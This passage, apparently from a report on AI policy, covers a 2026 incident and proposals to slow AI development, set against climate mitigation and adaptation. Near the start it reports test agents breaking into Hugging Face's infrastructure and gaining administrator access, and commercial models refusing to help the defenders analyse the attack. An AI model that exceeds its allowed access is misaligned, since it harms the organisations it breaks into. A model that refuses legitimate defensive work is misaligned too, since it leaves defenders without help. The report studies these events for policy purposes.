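The missing safeguards also made a large difference. OpenAI later ran the same kind of test using the software and instructions it uses in ChatGPT, and found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. This suggests that ordinary use is much safer than the July tests were, though OpenAI made the measurement itself.

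These facts are good evidence of the damage in these cases, but weaker evidence that the next case will end as well. Hugging Face, a technology company that uses AI to look for intruders, detected this one within days. The Australian agency learned of its break-in from an email 12 weeks after it happened. The agents that broke into Hugging Face went from running commands on one machine to administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours, over a weekend. They were looking for clues about a test, and agents with another aim could have done more harm with the same access.

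Researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). But some preparations can be made quickly and without warning of a particular attack. For example, Hugging Face has changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes, any day of the week.

Hugging Face found that commercial AI models refused to analyse the attack because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. It used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. It now advises other organisations to choose and check such a model in advance. GLM-5.2 was good enough for this work even though it lags behind the leading models, so restrictions on open models can also hurt defenders.

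A crisis doesn't guarantee that anyone will prepare for the next one. In *Notes from the other existential risk*, the climate campaigner compares the reaction to the attack with the reaction to extreme weather. People are shocked, then others play the event down, and then the news moves on. In this case, people played it down by pointing out that OpenAI had deliberately turned the safeguards off. That's true, but developers still need to measure what their models can do without safeguards. Australia is a partial counterexample, since its government promised a new law after a minor incident.

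OpenAI made its own changes, including pausing some training. It now requires monitoring of its most capable models during tests that let them use software tools. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If that rule had covered the alert of 27 June, the test would have stopped two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

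Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI follows the rule. The investigation of the July attack depended on OpenAI's invitation, and its report came out more than six weeks after the attack. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigations of such incidents, with access to the models, complete records and staff. A narrower first inquiry could give the public the basic facts sooner.

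## Proposals to slow AI development so that society can adapt

Cutting emissions slows sea-level rise and gives builders more time to finish dikes, so mitigation helps adaptation as well as reducing the need for it. In 2026, staff and leaders at the largest AI companies began asking for a similar slowdown in AI development. The companies paused or delayed their own training that autumn for between 11 days and about six weeks, but many of the defences society needs take years to build.

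### How emission cuts buy time

The IPCC's sixth assessment estimates that each 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45 °C. The world emits roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, so

warming per year ≈ 0.45 °C × 40 / 1,000 = 0.018 °C.

At that rate, another half a degree of warming takes about 28 years. If emissions fell by half, it would take 56. If they fell to net zero, carbon dioxide would stop adding to the warming and that half degree might never happen. Other gases complicate the figures, but the relationship holds well enough to show that cutting emissions lowers both the rate of warming and its final level, whereas burning the same total amount of coal more slowly would lower only the rate.

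Economists have built models that choose how much to spend on mitigation and how much on adaptation. Kelly de Bruin, Rob Dellink and Richard Tol (2009) made an early one, AD-DICE, by adding adaptation to William Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy. In each period,

net damage = gross damage × (1 − share prevented by adaptation) + cost of adaptation.

Suppose warming would do $100 billion of damage and sea walls prevent 40% of it, saving $40 billion. If emission cuts first halve the damage to $50 billion, the same walls save only $20 billion. The walls also reduce the harm from each tonne of carbon, so cutting emissions is worth less. Mitigation and adaptation therefore partly replace each other. The model still includes both, because the first cuts and the first walls are much cheaper than the last. Adaptation prevents most of the avoidable damage in the early decades, and mitigation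 prevents most of it later.

But AD-DICE works in ten-year periods, and adaptation reduces damage in the same period in which people pay for it. Damage depends on how warm the planet is, not on how fast it warmed. A wall in this model can't be finished too late, so the model doesn't count extra time to adapt as a benefit of cutting emissions.

AD-MERGE, a later model, includes protection that people have to build up in advance. Olivier Bahn, de Bruin and Camille Fertel (2019) used it in *Will Adaptation Delay the Transition to Clean Energy Systems?* and found that adaptation would delay the transition to clean energy but not prevent it. Using both policies worked better than using either alone. Mitigation also supports adaptation, because a sea wall lasts longer and is a better investment when the sea rises slowly.

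### What the AI proposals would slow

Staged release slows the spread of a model but not the growth of capabilities. OpenAI used it for GPT-2 in 2019, publishing larger versions over about nine months, and Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview similarly gave defenders a head start. A developer can enforce such a delay only on its own model. Alaga and Schuett proposed a broader pause in *Coordinated pausing*. If one developer's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer would stop work and the others would stop related work.

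In July 2026, over a thousand employees of frontier AI companies called for tools that would make a wider slowdown possible. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,386 signatories and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, because society may need "the option to buy time". The statement does not itself slow development or specify how long a slowdown should last. Anthropic had earlier suggested a global mechanism, loosely modelled on missile treaties, to slow or pause AI so that society could catch up, but Scientific American found that the suggestion had few specifics.

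Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He wrote that AI was speeding up its own development and that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. He wanted the extra time mainly for alignment, which means making models behave as intended, but he also thought it would help public debate.

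The first step in his plan is for companies to admit outside evaluators, which they can do on their own and which Anthropic committed to doing. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. The second step needs government help, partly because rivals that agree to hold back their products risk penalties under competition law. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) advises companies on that problem.

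The training pauses have been much shorter than a year. OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models in September after a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. It resumed training 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI described its new safeguards three weeks after resuming, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

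In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if security and alignment hadn't improved enough by January. No incident had prompted it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Smaller research projects continued, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Both companies also kept releasing frontier models, and Anthropic brought out Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*.

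Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after it trains a model that advances the frontier, during which it won't use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at every frontier company, which an agency could extend. Regulators could also block the training or use of models above certain capability levels unless safety had improved to match. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that the essay doesn't specify these levels, and that Amodei describes Anthropic's own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

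### How much time this would gain

A six-week delay to one stage of training may delay dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks, because the company's other research continues. Lifland (2026) estimated the effects in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, using a model of AI progress built by his group, the AI Futures Project.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
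| Six-week pretraining delay at Anthropic | Dangerous capabilities: 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait, kept up for every new model | Full automation of AI research: about 2 weeks; nearly all white-collar work: about 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait for every model improvement, from January 2027 | Full automation of AI research: about 2 months; nearly all white-collar work: 3.5–5 months |

These estimates are medians from very wide ranges. The group wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does. Lifland thinks the figure for the pretraining delay is a little too low, but even if it were five times as large, the gain would be only about two weeks.

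Slowing AI adds to the warning time, so a protective measure is ready if

warning time + time gained ≥ lead time.

Suppose society has four months of warning, the average lag between closed and open models. The lead times of past programmes then leave these shortfalls:

| Measure | Lead time | Extra time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing a serious flaw in software, for repairs completed by May 2026 | 2 weeks | None |
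| Wage insurance | 12 months | 8 months |
| National sewage testing for disease | 17 months | 13 months |
| DNA screening | 29 months | 25 months |
| New school curriculum | About 50 months | 46 months |

Five extra months, the most that Lifland expects from the 60–90-day wait, would not be enough for any of the four slower measures. A year would be enough for wage insurance. Two years would also be enough for sewage testing, but DNA screening would still be a month late, although in practice the warning about biological misuse came well over a year before the rule. A slowdown that is too short would still reduce the time without protection, and five months would cut it from 13 months to 8 for sewage testing.

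A lasting reduction in the rate of progress would help more than a single pause. If capability doubles every four months, work on a measure that takes 24 months to put in place has to start when models are at 1/64 of the dangerous level. If capability doubled every eight months, work could start at 1/8 of that level, when officials would have better evidence of the danger. A single six-week pause would delay each later stage of capability by six weeks at most.

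Slowing development does little about skills that models already have. OpenAI rated a model "High" for biological capability in July 2025, and slowing development in 2027 wouldn't change what that model can do. Only defences or limits on access help with such skills.

### Delay or a lower level of capability?

Most of these proposals would delay AI development without limiting it, like burning the same coal more slowly. A company that postpones a training run in November can train the same model in January. Meanwhile, other researchers keep improving their methods, and the cost of reaching any given capability falls each year, as Toner describes.

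Amodei's capability thresholds could do more than delay AI development, because the limit would stay in place if nobody solved the safety problem. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, went further on the same day in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) may become relative to humans, even if companies learn to align it perfectly. But these limits would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved, so they too may only delay development.

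Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a great deal, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI suggests measuring capability with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that companies calculate the score differently. OpenAI doesn't explain what role governments would have or what would happen to a company that broke the limits.

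Delay can prevent harm when the harm comes from the speed of change. The Wadden Sea flats might survive a slow rise in sea level, and in Esposito and Zhang's model a sudden gain in efficiency eliminates far more paid work than a gradual one. But an AI model that can help a novice spread a disease is just as dangerous if it arrives two years later, unless somebody has used those years to build defences. A pause in AI can therefore replace less adaptation than emission cuts can, because emission cuts reduce the height a sea wall must eventually reach, while a pause leaves the eventual defensive task about as large.

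### Objections to slowing down

If one AI developer slows down, its competitors may not. This is a harder problem for AI than for climate, because emission cuts add up. If a country responsible for 10% of carbon dioxide emissions stopped emitting, warming from carbon dioxide would slow by about 10% even if nobody else acted. But if the leading AI developer stops and a rival is three months behind, the rival can reach the same level within about three months. A single company can therefore delay AI progress by little more than its lead.

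Chinese developers partly depend on American ones, though, so an American slowdown would leave them with less to copy. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are 6 to 7 months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. It concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, and that longer delays before release might even preserve it.

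Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than any American lead, so he wants a pause and then a deal with China. The two positions are compatible. A six-week delay could easily fit within a lead of 6 to 14 months, but a delay of two years, the upper end of Amodei's hopes, might last longer than the lead.

President Trump rejected a slowdown within days of Amodei's first essay, arguing that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also called the campaign a conspiracy that helps China, while Chinese state media called it an American plan to contain China and European governments said that halting AI was not an option (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). If the American and Chinese governments each believe that slowing down helps the other, an agreement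 between them will be difficult.

Trump's refusal leaves room for some measures. The White House has since established a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and its voluntary accord with AI companies encourages outside evaluation. Democratic victories in the November midterm elections have made safety legislation more likely, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. But a federal waiting period would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress. Amodei considers the situation urgent, so he also wants any federal law to let states pass stricter rules in most areas.

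Slowing AI also delays its benefits. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, a year's delay could mean many deaths that earlier cures would have prevented. Supporters of a slowdown can reply that people would keep using existing models and that hospitals adopt new technology slowly anyway, so a year's delay in developing new models might delay treatments by less than a year. But slow adoption also weakens the case for slowing AI to protect jobs, because it already delays much of the job losses.

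Some critics think the leading companies want rules that would protect them from competitors. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of this in 2025. The economist Alex Tabarrok replied, according to UA.News, that companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of public view, whereas the debate about AI is public. Amodei's rules would apply only to frontier companies, so they should spare small ones. But the rules would still give a few companies and a government agency great influence over when everyone else gets a technology.

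*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes that a citizens' assembly independent of AI companies and national governments decide how fast frontier AI develops. France's climate assembly of 150 citizens chosen by lot met for about nine months in 2019 and 2020. A worldwide assembly would probably take longer, so this proposal would also take time to put into effect.

Finally, people may waste the time they gain. Coastal governments have had decades of notice and still lack the money for defences. The AI companies, however, used their pauses. OpenAI's agents searched for ways out of its research systems, and the company repaired the flaws they found. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with over 100 more to follow, and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems.

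Almost all of this work protects the companies' own systems. One exception is OpenAI's discovery of a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, which Brotli's developers then fixed. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research found other weaknesses at OpenAI in a separate review and hadn't verified the company's repairs. The blogger thezvi complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators haven't received the full access that companies promised. Outsiders therefore have trouble judging how well companies use a pause. A pause that companies spend on their own systems also doesn't give hospitals money to replace their computers.

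### Does hope of one policy weaken the other?

Al Gore, then a US senator, attacked adaptation in his 1992 book *Earth in the Balance*. He called the belief that people can adapt to almost anything "a kind of laziness" and thought it arrogant to assume that they could react in time. By 2008 he had changed his mind. He told *The Economist* that he used to think adaptation took effort away from prevention, but he now said that poor countries were vulnerable and needed help.

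This is a worry about what economists call moral hazard, where people take more risks when they expect protection. Some experiments suggest that adaptation doesn't seriously weaken public support for emission cuts. Evans, Milfont and Lawrence reported the opposite effect in *Considering Local Adaptation Increases Willingness to Mitigate* (2014), perhaps because planning for floods makes climate change feel closer. Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015) found no sign that learning about adaptation reduced support for emission cuts.

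However, an easy solution can weaken support for a costly one. In *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (2019), Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein found that participants were less willing to support a carbon tax when they were told about a plan to enrol households in green energy by default. The effect disappeared when the researchers explained how little the plan would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. The experiment compared two ways of cutting emissions, so it is only indirect evidence about adaptation. The levees in Bangladesh that attract people to the floodplain are a physical example of moral hazard.

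The AI version of Gore's charge is that talk of resilience gives governments an excuse not to restrict dangerous models. Kapoor and Narayanan's test for restrictions could provide that excuse if officials counted defences that have been proposed but not built as alternatives. Hagmann and colleagues' result suggests that anyone who offers a defence as an alternative should also say how much harm it would prevent and when it would be ready.

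The opposite mistake is to neglect defences because restraint might make them unnecessary. Pielke, Prins, Rayner and Sarewitz argued in *Lifting the Taboo on Adaptation* (2007) that climate policy had made this mistake for years. Governments adopted the climate treaty in 1992 but agreed on a broad framework for adaptation only in 2010. The Climate Policy Initiative found that adaptation received about 5% of the world's climate finance in 2021 and 2022. Both facts fit the argument but don't prove it. Solar farms earn money for private investors and most sea walls don't, so adaptation would probably have received less than mitigation even without a taboo.

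The equivalent mistake for AI would be to postpone work on hospital networks or disease surveillance because companies might slow down or governments might keep dangerous models from spreading. American policy in 2026 doesn't fit either theory neatly. The administration has rejected a slowdown, but it hasn't invested consistently in defences either. It has introduced DNA screening but also proposed deep cuts at the federal cybersecurity agency.
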